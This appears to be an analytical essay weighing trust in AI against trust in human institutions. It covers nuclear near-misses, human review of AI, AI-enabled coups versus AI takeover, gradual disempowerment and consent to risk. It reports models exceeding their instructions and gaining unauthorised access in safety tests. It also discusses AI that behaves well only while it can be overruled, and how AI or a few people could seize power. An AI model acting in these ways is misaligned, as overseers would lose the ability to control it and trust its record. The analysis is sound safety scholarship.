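On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. He thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The cause turned out to be sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov, who had trained as an engineer, later said that his colleagues were professional soldiers and might have acted differently.

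American systems failed in similar ways. In November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on warning screens as a large Soviet attack. In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip produced another false warning. Both times, officers checked separate satellites and radars, which showed no attack.

Two systematic reviews have counted such events. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* (2014) lists 13 cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002. *A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) uses a wider definition and lists 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war. None did, which optimists can credit to the safeguards. If each incident had an independent 5 percent chance of ending in war, the chance of avoiding war in all 60 would have been 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 percent, so the typical incident probably carried a lower risk. At 1 percent per incident,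 the chance of avoiding war would have been about 55 percent, so the record is compatible with a 45 percent chance that human institutions would have started a nuclear war by now.

Separate sources of information helped to prevent disaster in these cases, and AI could weaken that protection. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) report in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If copies of one model interpreted the satellite data, read the radar and advised the officer on duty, one mistake could get past every check.

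AI could also add a check where people tend to fail together. An officer under pressure from frightened superiors might benefit from a calm second opinion, provided it came from a system with its own data and different weaknesses.

Having many different governments also helps when some of them fail. By the end of 2021, Peru had recorded about 6,000 Covid-19 deaths per million people and New Zealand about 10. New Zealand had the advantage of being a remote island country, but such contrasts still let other governments see what worked. If every government had followed one adviser, whether human or AI, there would have been less to compare, and a bad policy would have done damage everywhere.

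### Reversibility

The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000 in 2025. South Africa built six and dismantled them all. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but there are only nine today. So governments can give up a dangerous technology, or never acquire it, even when it brings them power.

Human institutions can also undo their own good work. New START was the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Any plan that relies on a treaty to keep AI halted for a century has to account for the chance of a similar breakdown.

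People can still reverse their decisions about AI fairly easily. After its security test went wrong, AISI paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access, introduced live monitoring and redesigned the tests. It resumed most of its testing within about two months, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A public body made a serious mistake, reported it and corrected it, which is roughly what supporters of human institutions hope for, although nobody could reverse the effects on the people outside the test.

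The decision to use AI may also become harder to reverse as people come to depend on it. Axios reports that Anthropic has no plans to release a stronger model called Model 2, yet its staff already use that model "heavily". A company can still switch such a system off, but doing so becomes more disruptive as the amount of work that only the system can do grows. Shutting down a superintelligence that controlled essential services might cause intolerable harm even if it never resisted.

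### What survivors cannot see

All these comparisons use events that left someone to record them, so they are subject to survivorship bias, the error of judging from survivors alone. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald studied damage to returning bombers. The holes showed where a bomber could be hit and still get home, so the places without holes needed armour. The bias is total for human extinction, because no historian would be left to describe a case in which institutions let humanity die out.

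Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of extinction since 1945 has been either 0.1 percent or 2 percent a year. Humanity would have had a 92 percent chance of lasting 80 years in the safer world, and a 20 percent chance in the more dangerous one. An observer on another planet could treat our survival as evidence for the safer world, by about 4.6 to 1. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that we can't reason like that observer without underestimating the danger, because we could never have found ourselves in a world where humanity had died out. (The word "anthropic" in the title has nothing to do with the company.)

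Teruji Thomas (2024) rejects this argument in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. An example from the philosopher John Leslie suggests one reason to reject it. A prisoner faces fifty expert marksmen, hears them all fire and finds himself alive. He could not have observed his own death, but he can still reasonably conclude that they meant to miss. If the comparison is sound, humanity's survival is some evidence that the danger was low.

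The dispute matters less for nuclear war, which would probably leave many survivors. If Petrov's superiors had launched their missiles, people would probably still be around to write about it. The absence of such a war is therefore real evidence about institutions, though not enough to rule out a great deal of luck. The dispute matters more for the argument that institutions will continue to prevent extinction because they always have. The same caution applies to a developer who points out that no AI has destroyed humanity so far.

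### AI has no record at this level of power

The other limit is that much of the record covers AI systems that had little opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only the four incidents of unauthorised access, or about one in 120 million. In AISI's test, the model exceeded its instructions in 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five. Most of the transcripts gave the model no chance to reach outside systems, whereas every run of AISI's test did. A low overall rate of misbehaviour can therefore be a poor guide to how often a system would misbehave if it had the opportunity.

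No AI system has yet had the chance to take control of a country. Statisticians have a rule of thumb that if none of *n* similar trials fails, we can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. After 300 safe trials, the limit would be 1 percent. For AI with the power of a government, *n* is zero, so the rule gives no limit. Trials in which a system has less power count only if it would behave the same way with more, which is what people want to find out.

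Human institutions have held the power to destroy civilisation, and their record with it includes several frightening moments. They have no record of supervising a system more intelligent than themselves, or of banning one permanently and worldwide. Going ahead requires trusting AI with power it has never held, but halting also requires trusting institutions with a task they have never performed, so the comparison is less one-sided than it appears.

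### Using AI without handing over power

People can use AI and institutions together. A government could ask AI systems for forecasts, drafts and criticism while officials made the decisions and kept the ability to change them. Anthropic divided the work in a similar way when it searched for incidents. It had its Claude model review the 9.2 million transcripts picked out by an initial scan, which no team of people could have read. An earlier AI search of a smaller collection had missed some transcripts with internet access. The company noticed the gap only while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluation group, and noticing it led to the discovery of the fourth incident.

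Keeping people in charge doesn't always produce better decisions. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. Combining them tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. As AI improves, human reviewers will probably replace good decisions with bad ones more often.

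Review can still be worthwhile if the mistakes it prevents are serious enough. Let *e* be the share of AI recommendations that are badly wrong, *c* the share of those that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of good recommendations that they wrongly reject. If a bad decision does harm *H* and rejecting a good one does harm *L*, review is worthwhile when

*c* × *e* × *H* > *f* × (1 − *e*) × *L*.

Suppose an AI is badly wrong 2 percent of the time, and reviewers catch half of those mistakes but wrongly reject a tenth of its good recommendations. Review is then worthwhile only if a bad decision does at least about ten times as much harm as rejecting a good one. For small grants, a quick automatic decision with a right of appeal may be better. For launching missiles or giving an AI control of the electricity grid, a mistake would do so much more harm that review is worthwhile even if officials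 are usually less accurate than the AI.

The formula assumes that reviewers check the recommendations. An official who has approved 999 sensible recommendations may not read the next one carefully, and an office that has used AI for ten years may no longer employ anyone who could do the work without it. The power to reverse a decision would then be only formal. Institutions could test whether they can still use it by regularly doing some of the work without AI, and by adding deliberate errors to the recommendations to see how many their reviewers catch.

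A mixed arrangement also produces the track record that AI lacks. Officials could compare the AI's advice with what happened, then extend its responsibilities where it had done well and withdraw them where it had not. This could secure many of the benefits of better forecasting and administration without trusting AI with irreversible power, so a supporter of going ahead has to show that the remaining benefits are worth the additional risk. But the method becomes unreliable as officials approach the decision to give up their ability to overrule the AI. A system with bad aims might behave well as long as people could overrule it, and its record would then look the same as that of a system with good aims.

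## If control is lost, is it worse to lose it to AI or to a few people?

If people lose the power to overrule AI systems, an AI might take control itself, or a president, a general or the head of an AI company might use AI to seize power. Reducing one of these dangers can increase the other. An AI that always obeys its owner is less likely to take control but more useful to a would-be dictator. Suppose, with invented figures, that making AI more obedient would cut the chance of an AI takeover from 10 to 5 percent and raise the chance of a human one from 5 to 10 percent. That would be an improvement only if an AI takeover would be worse than a human one.

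### How a few people could seize power

Even dictators depend on other people today, as *AI-enabled coups* points out. They need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and these people can refuse. Advanced AI could do both jobs. According to the summary in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, the likeliest plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and even established democracies are at risk. Forethought, a research organisation, is most concerned about three possibilities:

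- leaders could make a whole AI workforce loyal to them alone
- someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect
- a few people could have exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that countries might want their adversaries to keep people in charge of weapons. A country could want this without trusting those people, as long as it feared them less than autonomous weapons that pursue military goals without compassion.

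A coup of this kind would also make an AI takeover easier. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* observes that the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use other people to control it. Some attempted human takeovers might therefore end with the AI in charge, so obedience may be a worse option than it appears in the opening example.

### Davidson's argument

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note, that a takeover by people could be worse than one by AI. He starts with how each gets its values. Evolution favoured people who were selfish when they could get away with it, and ordinary life often still rewards this. AI developers try to reward only kind and honest behaviour, and they can monitor a model's actions, and even its reasoning, much more closely than anyone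 can monitor a person's.

The people who seize power are also unlikely to be typical. Davidson expects them to be self-obsessed and ruthless, and some might be sadistic or want revenge. An AI with strange goals would have no particular reason to be cruel. It would also be very capable, so it would be less likely to make a disastrous mistake when dealing with threats. However, a dictator could avoid the same mistakes by taking an AI's advice.

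Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a takeover by a few people, but he gives several reasons for doubt. An AI that took over would be one whose training had failed in some important way, so the good behaviour of most AI systems is little evidence of how it would behave. As developers run out of internet text, they may also increasingly train models on tasks that a computer marks, which rewards finishing on time and using resources well, whether or not the model is kind. An AI with mostly such motives might fill the future with activity that is worthless to people. A dictator might behave better once secure, because much cruelty serves to gain or keep power.

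### What selection does to the averages

Even if AI systems have better values than humans on average, those that seize power could have worse values than the humans who would. Suppose the quality of values is scored so that humans follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while AI systems follow one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. If only those who score below −1 seize power, the AI systems that do so will have a lower average score than the humans who do.

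For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average score of those below a limit *c* is

μ − σ × φ(*z*)/Φ(*z*), where *z* = (*c* − μ)/σ.

Here φ(*z*) is the height of the standard normal curve at *z*, and Φ(*z*) is the share of the curve that lies below *z*.

| | Average of all | Share scoring below −1 | Average of those who seize power |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 16% | −1.5 |
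| AI systems | 1 | 25% | −2.8 |

AI is better on average, but the AI systems that seize power are worse than the people who do. With the same means and limit, a smaller difference in spread would give the same result, as long as the standard deviation for AI is more than about a quarter larger than the one for humans. But the AI spread partly reflects our ignorance of what future systems will want, so better evidence about their goals could shrink it.

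Davidson draws a similar graph but thinks it is partly wrong, because whether someone seizes power depends more on their restraint, or respect for the law and other people's freedom, than on how good their goals are. A person with admirable goals but no restraint would want power to achieve them. An AI takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to teach the AI restraint, but only moderate evidence that its goals were bad.

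To include this distinction in the example, suppose the least restrained 16 percent of people and 25 percent of AI systems seize power, and let ρ be the correlation between restraint and good values. If restraint and good values are jointly normal, the average score of those who seize power is about −1.5ρ for people and 1 − 3.8ρ for AI systems.

| Correlation between restraint and good values (ρ) | People who seize power | AI systems that seize power |
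|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | −2.8 |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.2 |

The AI systems do better on average if the correlation is below about 0.44. The correlation could also differ between the two groups. If it were 1 for people, because coups attract cruel people, and 0.5 for AI, the averages would be −1.5 for people and −0.9 for AI. Nobody has measured either correlation, so the calculation shows what Davidson's conclusion depends on but not whether it is correct.

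### Would a human ruler at least want people?

In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said he thinks Davidson's argument is right if it is easy to give AI the goals its developers intend, and wrong if it is hard. The difficulty affects both how likely a takeover is and how bad it would be. Hubinger also expects it to become harder to give AI the intended goals as companies train models more by rewarding results.

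Another reply is that a sufficiently capable AI would behave well during training whatever its goals were, so we could not infer its goals from its good behaviour. Defenders of Davidson's view ask what evidence there is that a model like Claude would start behaving badly if it believed it had taken over the world. There is little such evidence, but the reply is about much more capable systems, for which there is no evidence either way.

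Several commenters would rather lose control to a few people than to an AI because we know roughly what people care about. Once people have food and shelter, most of what they want requires other people to exist, whether they want love or want everyone to cower before them. An AI's goals might not require any people. In past experiments, trained systems have learned goals their developers didn't intend. For example, an image classifier learned to spot measuring rulers in photographs instead of tumours.

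The counter-argument is that no human has ever had absolute power. Past conquerors needed soldiers, workers and allies, which limited how many people they could kill. A dictator with advanced AI would need none of them, and might prefer artificial companions to human ones. What is known about human values makes extinction less likely under a human ruler than under AI, but it gives much less assurance that most people would survive or live well.

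Commenters also disagree about whether people could recover from a human takeover. Human rulers die, change their minds and have children who may be kinder. Advanced AI could weaken these limits by keeping a dictator alive, supplying flattering advice and preventing rebellion. Even so, a world with people in it has some chance of improving, whereas extinction is permanent. This gives someone who fears extinction most a reason to prefer the human ruler, but Davidson's point about sadism and revenge may matter more to someone who thinks deliberate cruelty on a vast scale would be worse.

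The two takeovers also differ in what people would lose. Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* separates three kinds of disempowerment: domination, in which AI has illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, in which people can't build good lives; and disenfranchisement, in which humans have no influence over how civilisation develops. Humanity would keep some influence under a dictator, since one human would still be making decisions. But that would be little comfort to everyone else, who could suffer domination and incapacitation just as badly as under an AI.

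Anyone using this comparison to choose safety research also needs to consider which takeovers the research would prevent. One commenter notes that extra alignment work matters when developers would otherwise narrowly fail. An AI they narrowly failed to align would probably have values closer to human ones than a typical AI that seized power. If so, preventing its takeover but allowing a human one would be a worse trade than a comparison of average AI and human takeovers suggests.

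None of this is a good argument for going ahead with advanced AI. Advanced AI is what makes the human takeover in Davidson's comparison possible, so a successful halt would prevent both that and an AI takeover. Ordinary dictatorships would still exist, and they are terrible, but their rulers need other people's cooperation.

### How far should distrust extend?

Davidson's critics distrust AI because its values may differ from ours. People's values also differ from one another's, and in his 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks how far the usual arguments against trusting AI also apply to people. The title extends his term "deep atheism", which Nielsen (2025), in *Notes on deep atheism*, defines as a fundamental distrust toward the universe.

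Carlsmith begins with Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile. If a powerful AI had almost all human values but lacked our dislike of boredom, it might fill the future with endless repetitions of one perfect experience, and Yudkowsky would consider that future worthless. The idea is that two sets of values can agree in ordinary life but lead to very different outcomes when someone pursues them to the limit. Under most moral theories, for example, giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. But with unlimited power, a person who wanted to maximise happiness might fill the universe with blissful beings, while one who only wanted to minimise suffering might remove all life from it.

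Humans also differ in their values. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with the repeated perfect experience that Yudkowsky rejects. If small differences in values are enough to ruin the future, Yudkowsky should fear those friends almost as much as an AI that only wants to make paperclips. By the same reasoning, none of us should trust anyone else with great power, or even our own future selves, since our values change.

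Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks many people would create a far better future than a paperclip-maker would. But anyone who trusts people and distrusts AI needs to explain the difference. They could say that human values would converge if everyone reflected carefully, but Carlsmith points out that this is a convenient psychological claim that still needs a defence. Or they could say that small differences in values do less damage than the theory implies, but that would also make a slightly misaligned AI less frightening. People share bodies, brains and upbringings that AI lacks, which is a reason to expect their values to differ less, but it doesn't show that the differences are small enough to justify trusting people over AI.

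He suggests that the problem is partly one of power. Societies have never relied on everyone having the same values. They use elections, courts and rival centres of power so that nobody has to find out what someone else would do with absolute power. On this view, asking whether a human or an AI would make the better dictator distracts from preventing either kind of dictatorship.

But dividing power isn't enough by itself. If many AI systems shared power and none cared about people, humanity could still do very badly, because it might have nothing to offer them and no way to defend itself. Carlsmith concludes that people, or systems that care about them, need enough power to protect what is good.

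A commenter on the essay objects to a stronger claim, that every powerful newcomer with different values makes us worse off. Population growth has surrounded each of us with billions of people who have their own aims and reduced each person's share of the world's power, yet few of us would prefer a world of 800 million people. Living among many AI systems could be similar. The commenter accepts that the comparison might fail if the systems were warlike or allied against humans, which are the cases that worry Carlsmith.

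### Losing control without a takeover

People might also lose control without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today for two reasons. People deliberately influence these systems by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the systems can't work without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

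In the United States, workers have received about 60 percent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI did nearly all the work more cheaply, most people would no longer earn the wages that give companies a reason to make what they want. Companies that kept people in charge of every decision would also fall behind those that didn't.

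A small disadvantage can have a large effect over time. Suppose, with invented figures, that companies under close human supervision and companies run by AI each start with half of the economy. The supervised companies grow by 20 percent a year and the AI-run companies by 30 percent. After 30 years the supervised companies would have grown 237-fold, but their share of the economy would have fallen from 50 to about 8 percent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, because people can grow richer while losing influence. Absolute disempowerment would follow if AI companies outbid people for land and energy until many people couldn't afford necessities.

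Governments would need people less too. They now depend on citizens for taxes, administration and military service, which has given them a reason to provide schools and share power. States that live on oil revenue can often be less responsive to their citizens, and a government that lived on taxes from AI companies might become similar. AI police wouldn't refuse to fire on a crowd, and they might also predict protests and prevent them.

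Culture could change as well. Today, an ideology that severely harms its followers can spread only so far because it needs living people to promote it, but AI systems could spread it without them. Changes in one area would also encourage changes in the others. For instance, companies could use their profits to lobby for laws that let them replace more people.

### Does it need misaligned AI?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the argument either relies on misaligned AI or describes a small group of people gaining power over the rest. If AI systems own nothing, all the income they produce goes to their owners. Those owners could still decide what the economy makes, and governments could tax the profits and share them out. The leaders of powerful states and companies would also have honest AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control. With only a few dozen such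 leaders, it is hard to see why they would all compete until none had any power. The note estimates that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, replied in an interview that ownership and good advice may not be enough. He compares today's owners with the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, but other people gained most of the new wealth. Kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. These examples show that owners can lose their position, but in both cases other people gained power, so the examples don't show that all humans could lose it together.

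His other reply is stronger. Duvenaud argues that even if everyone had a loyal AI representative, this might not solve collective action problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and everyone ends up worse off. Each country's representative might correctly say that giving the country's army to AI is dangerous, but that being the only one to refuse is more dangerous. The few dozen leaders could avoid this by making an agreement, but the dispute over pausing AI suggests that a small number of parties doesn't guarantee one.

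The sociological objection is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for including feedback that makes the situation worse but leaving out feedback that would slow the decline. In these accounts, society moves towards catastrophe with hardly any strikes, political movements or conflict. He thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause major upheaval before the technology arrives.

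That makes a smooth decline less likely, but people's ability to resist depends on when they start. A strike works while employers need workers, and a mutiny requires human soldiers. Jedlička's objection is strong if people respond early, but much weaker if the early changes are pleasant, with rising incomes and better services, and people object only after AI has taken over most jobs. Dependence on AI could also make a late response damaging, even if people kept the legal right to switch it off, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes.

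### Trusting institutions that no longer need people

Gradual disempowerment complicates the choice between trusting AI and trusting institutions. Governments and companies have had their own reason to consider people's interests, like the local mechanic in Hardin's account of trust, because they have needed people. Their whole record, including the eradication of smallpox and the mistakes over Covid-19, was built under that condition, so it is weaker evidence of how they would behave once AI did most of the work.

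This is a problem for people who would go ahead because they distrust institutions, since the institutions they already dislike might remain in charge and have less reason to listen to them. It is also a problem for people who would go ahead because they expect existing institutions to control AI and share its benefits. Halting would preserve society's dependence on human work, which gives ordinary people some of their influence, but people would still have to do that work.

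Institutions sometimes keep serving people after they find another source of income. Norway remained a democracy after it discovered large oil reserves in 1969. It had strong institutions before the money arrived, which suggests that timing matters. But Norway still needed its citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so it is only a partial test of what would happen if a government needed none of them.

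People could also keep what matters to them without supervising every AI system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes control over AI from control over the things people care about. A family could have a secure home, a reliable income and a meaningful vote without understanding the systems that run the power grid. To keep these things, they would need rights that others could not easily take away, such as shares in AI companies, and courts willing to enforce those rights. Waiting would give people time to negotiate such rights while governments and employers still need their cooperation. A promise to share the wealth later would be less reliable, because by then the people who made it might have little reason to keep it.

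## Who may take this risk on behalf of everyone?

Even if people secured a share of AI's benefits in advance, they would still share its dangers, and the companies building it have asked almost nobody's permission. The argument for going ahead works only if those who decide are entitled to take the risk for everyone. Showing that advanced AI is the best bet available doesn't show that they are. Similarly, a mountain guide who has found the safest route down should still ask the clients before leading them onto it.

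### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a passenger in a taxi with two close relatives. The bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver asks whether to try to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. Nobody had a reliable estimate of the chance that GPT-5 would cause disaster, far more was at stake than in the taxi, and Altman had asked few or none of the 8 billion people concerned. Häggström thinks each of these differences gave Altman more reason for restraint than the driver had.

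The larger stakes could also be a reason to take the risk, because the possible benefits of AI are worth much more than five minutes. In Bostrom's view, the passengers are dying and the hospital is on the other side of the bridge. Many such passengers would tell the driver to jump, but the driver should still ask them, as a surgeon should ask a patient before a risky operation. Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery therefore supports Häggström on consent.

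### If everyone had a veto

In medicine, informed consent means a doctor explains the risks and the patient can refuse. Häggström draws on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson to explain why this is hard to apply to projects that affect everyone. If each person had a veto, almost no large project could go ahead. Even if only one person in a million objected to advanced AI, there would be 8,000 vetoes. But Hansson thinks anything less than a veto shouldn't be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

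Häggström accepts this and asks for collective consent instead. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. He thinks companies would owe people this choice even if nobody died, since success would also transform work and the rest of society. In his 2026 essay on Bostrom, he sets the minimum at the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

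Collective consent gives much less protection than a veto. If 60 percent of people agreed, 3.2 billion would face a risk they had not accepted. Democracies impose some risk of death on people who vote against a policy, for example when they build roads or permit air pollution. They can justify this partly because the risk to each person is small, so a majority vote is probably not enough without some limit on the risk.

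There is no procedure for getting the world's consent. Americans make up about 4 percent of humanity, and an American election can't authorise a risk to the rest. Nearly a third of humanity is under 18, too young to vote in most countries. A vote of governments would be easier to organise, but many governments don't represent their citizens.

Häggström calls it a kind of paternalism to argue that people would agree to go ahead if they understood their own interests. He doesn't reject all paternalism, but he rejects it when the attempt to give people longer lives carries a large chance that everyone dies. Doctors don't operate on competent adults who refuse, even when the operation is clearly in their interest.

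### Nobody asked the people who would die during a halt

About 62 million people die each year, and halting advanced AI would remove whatever chance it gives them of living longer. In his 2023 blog post *Should GPT exist?*, Aaronson asks what right anyone has to take AI away now that the world has seen what it can do. He adds that nobody gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to introduce the printing press, electric power or cars. Those examples show that societies often accept great upheaval without a vote, but they are weaker precedents for accepting a risk of extinction, which none of those inventions carried when it arrived.

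Many people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them. On that view, developers who caused a catastrophe would be more to blame than a government that halted AI development and left people to die of disease. But a government that enforced a halt would be stopping others from working on a possible cure, which is more than failing to help. It would be like a police officer who stops a driver rushing a dying passenger to hospital at a speed that endangers pedestrians. The officer may be right to do so, but only after taking the passenger's life into account.

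If going ahead and halting both required everyone's consent, neither would be allowed. Sunstein makes this objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle. A consent requirement therefore can't show that halting is right. It gives somewhat better support to waiting while people decide, because survivors of a delay can vote again, while extinction would leave no one to vote. But people who die during the delay also lose their vote, so the argument supports a delay with a deadline.

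### Who gains from speed?

The old, sick and poor have more reason than others to want an early launch, as Bostrom accepts. The old and sick are also less able to wait for better odds. In his models, prioritarianism, the view that society should give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, generally favours an earlier launch.

The size of the effect depends on whom we count as worse off. Suppose a society has equal numbers of 80-year-olds with 8 years left and children with 70 years left, and a successful launch would give everyone 20 more years. As before, the limit is 71 percent for the old alone and 22 percent for the children alone.

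| Whose years count double | Highest risk worth taking for the society |
|---|---|
| Nobody's | 34% |
| The old people's | 41% |
| The children's | 29% |

Bostrom considers the view that people with few years left are worse off, other things being equal, which would give the old the stronger claim. He also considers a "full cup" view, on which a life is full at about seventy. On this view, dying before seventy is bad but living long past it adds little, so children have the stronger claim and the best launch date is significantly later. Bostrom rejects the full cup view, arguing that extra years seem to matter less in old age mainly because old people now tend to be ill and lonely. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people value the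 time they have, but weaker evidence about whether they would want centuries.

Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have less to lose from an early launch because they have fewer years left on average. Their populations are younger, but their life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years below that of the richest countries. But his argument for speed assumes that the poor would get the benefits. If the treatments went mainly to rich people, the poor would bear the same risk for little gain, and giving them priority would favour a later launch.

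We also can't assume that people want what these calculations imply is good for them. Young people do seem more worried, as Bostrom's analysis would predict. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 62 percent of Americans under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 29 percent of those aged 65 and over, although the question wasn't only about AI.

The people now making this decision have unusual interests in it. Bostrom notes that those who take part in a successful launch might gain disproportionate profits and glory. They would face the same danger as everyone else for a larger reward, so their willingness to take the risk is poor evidence that others should. Häggström recalls that DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for the benefit of humanity, that OpenAI began partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and that Anthropic and xAI began out of distrust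 of OpenAI. Each of the later groups thought it could be trusted more than an existing developer, but a group's confidence in itself is also poor evidence that others should trust it.

### How much risk do other industries impose?

Regulators let companies impose risk on people who never agreed to it, as long as the risk is small enough. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) cites the British nuclear regulator, which treats a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a single plant as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses the same figures for risks to the public from industry in general. Between those limits, a company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

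Other limits apply to accidents rather than to individuals.

| Event | Limit or target |
|---|---|
| A British industrial accident that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| Severe damage to a reactor core (International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers) | 1 in 10,000 a year for existing reactors, 1 in 100,000 for new ones |
| A failure that would destroy a large airliner (US and European certification) | about 1 in a billion per flight hour |

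In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would nearly or completely wipe out humanity by 2100, which is roughly 1 in 20,000 a year. The AI experts gave 3 percent, or about 1 in 2,600 a year. The risk to each person under the superforecasters' estimate is within the range where a British company would have to reduce it as far as reasonably practicable. The experts' estimate is about four times the level a regulator would call unacceptable.

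These comparisons favor AI because they are based on the risk to one person and leave out that everyone would die together. The British limit for an accident that kills 50 people is a 1 in 5,000 chance per year. An extinction would kill 160 million times as many people, and no industrial regulator has a limit for an accident of that size.

Industrial limits, however, rest on the assumption that society could manage without the plant or aircraft. The standard is different in surgery, where patients commonly accept a risk of death of around 2 percent in a heart bypass operation because the disease is dangerous too. The world without advanced AI would also fail an industrial test, since the superforecasters' 4 percent chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 is about 1 in 2,000 a year. So it matters whether people are more like patients or like neighbours of a power station. Those who want the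 benefits and accept the danger resemble patients, but the stricter limits seem fairer to those who have refused, because they are in the neighbours' position.

Regulators can enforce such small numbers because engineers have a way to estimate them. In probabilistic risk assessment, engineers list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each safety system would fail, and multiply the probabilities along every path to an accident. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for AI and criticizes current methods for often relying on selective testing and undocumented assumptions. The proposed method would expose those assumptions, but its results couldn't be as reliable as those for a reactor, because engineers have failure records for pumps and valves but none for a superintelligence.

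### The bomb and the atmosphere

People have faced a possible risk to all life before. During the Manhattan Project, physicists asked whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Most thought it wouldn't, and three of them studied the question closely. Their report is dated 1946, after the first test in July 1945. It found ignition very unlikely but concluded that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments made "further work on the subject highly desirable". Häggström sees a similar pattern with GPT-4. OpenAI's 2023 report said that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself and gathering resources, and OpenAI released it although the report also said that these risks needed further research.

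It is unclear whether anyone on the Manhattan Project set a limit on the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere. The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped if the chance had been above about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who did some of the main calculations, later insisted that ignition was impossible and not a matter of probability.

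Bethe could say this because he could calculate with well-tested physics, but AI developers have no comparable theory of what a superintelligence would do. The bomb test is also a bad precedent for consent. A small group decided on it in secret, after Germany, the rival that had prompted the project, had surrendered.

### Capability thresholds

AI companies' safety frameworks describe what a model must be able to do before stricter rules apply, and mostly avoid stating a probability. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The highest of the four ratings became the model's overall rating. OpenAI's own rules barred it from deploying a model still rated high or critical after safeguards.

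This approach makes sense because a company can test whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, but it can't test whether the model has a 1 percent chance of ending civilisation. A probability limit would encourage staff to produce whatever estimate allowed the launch.

A company can set a capability threshold without stating how much risk it has decided to impose. Two companies could follow identical frameworks even if one believes that a model just below the threshold has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe and the other believes the chance is one in a hundred. The public can't consent to a risk whose size nobody has stated. Häggström also points out that a finite set of tests can't cover every situation a model will encounter in use, and that staff have to run a model before they can test it, which is already dangerous if the model is good at manipulating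 people.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that public consultation can help set risk thresholds. That would divide the work sensibly, because the public could say how much risk is tolerable and specialists could work out which capabilities would exceed it. The specialists' part would still involve a lot of guesswork.

### The Faust parameter

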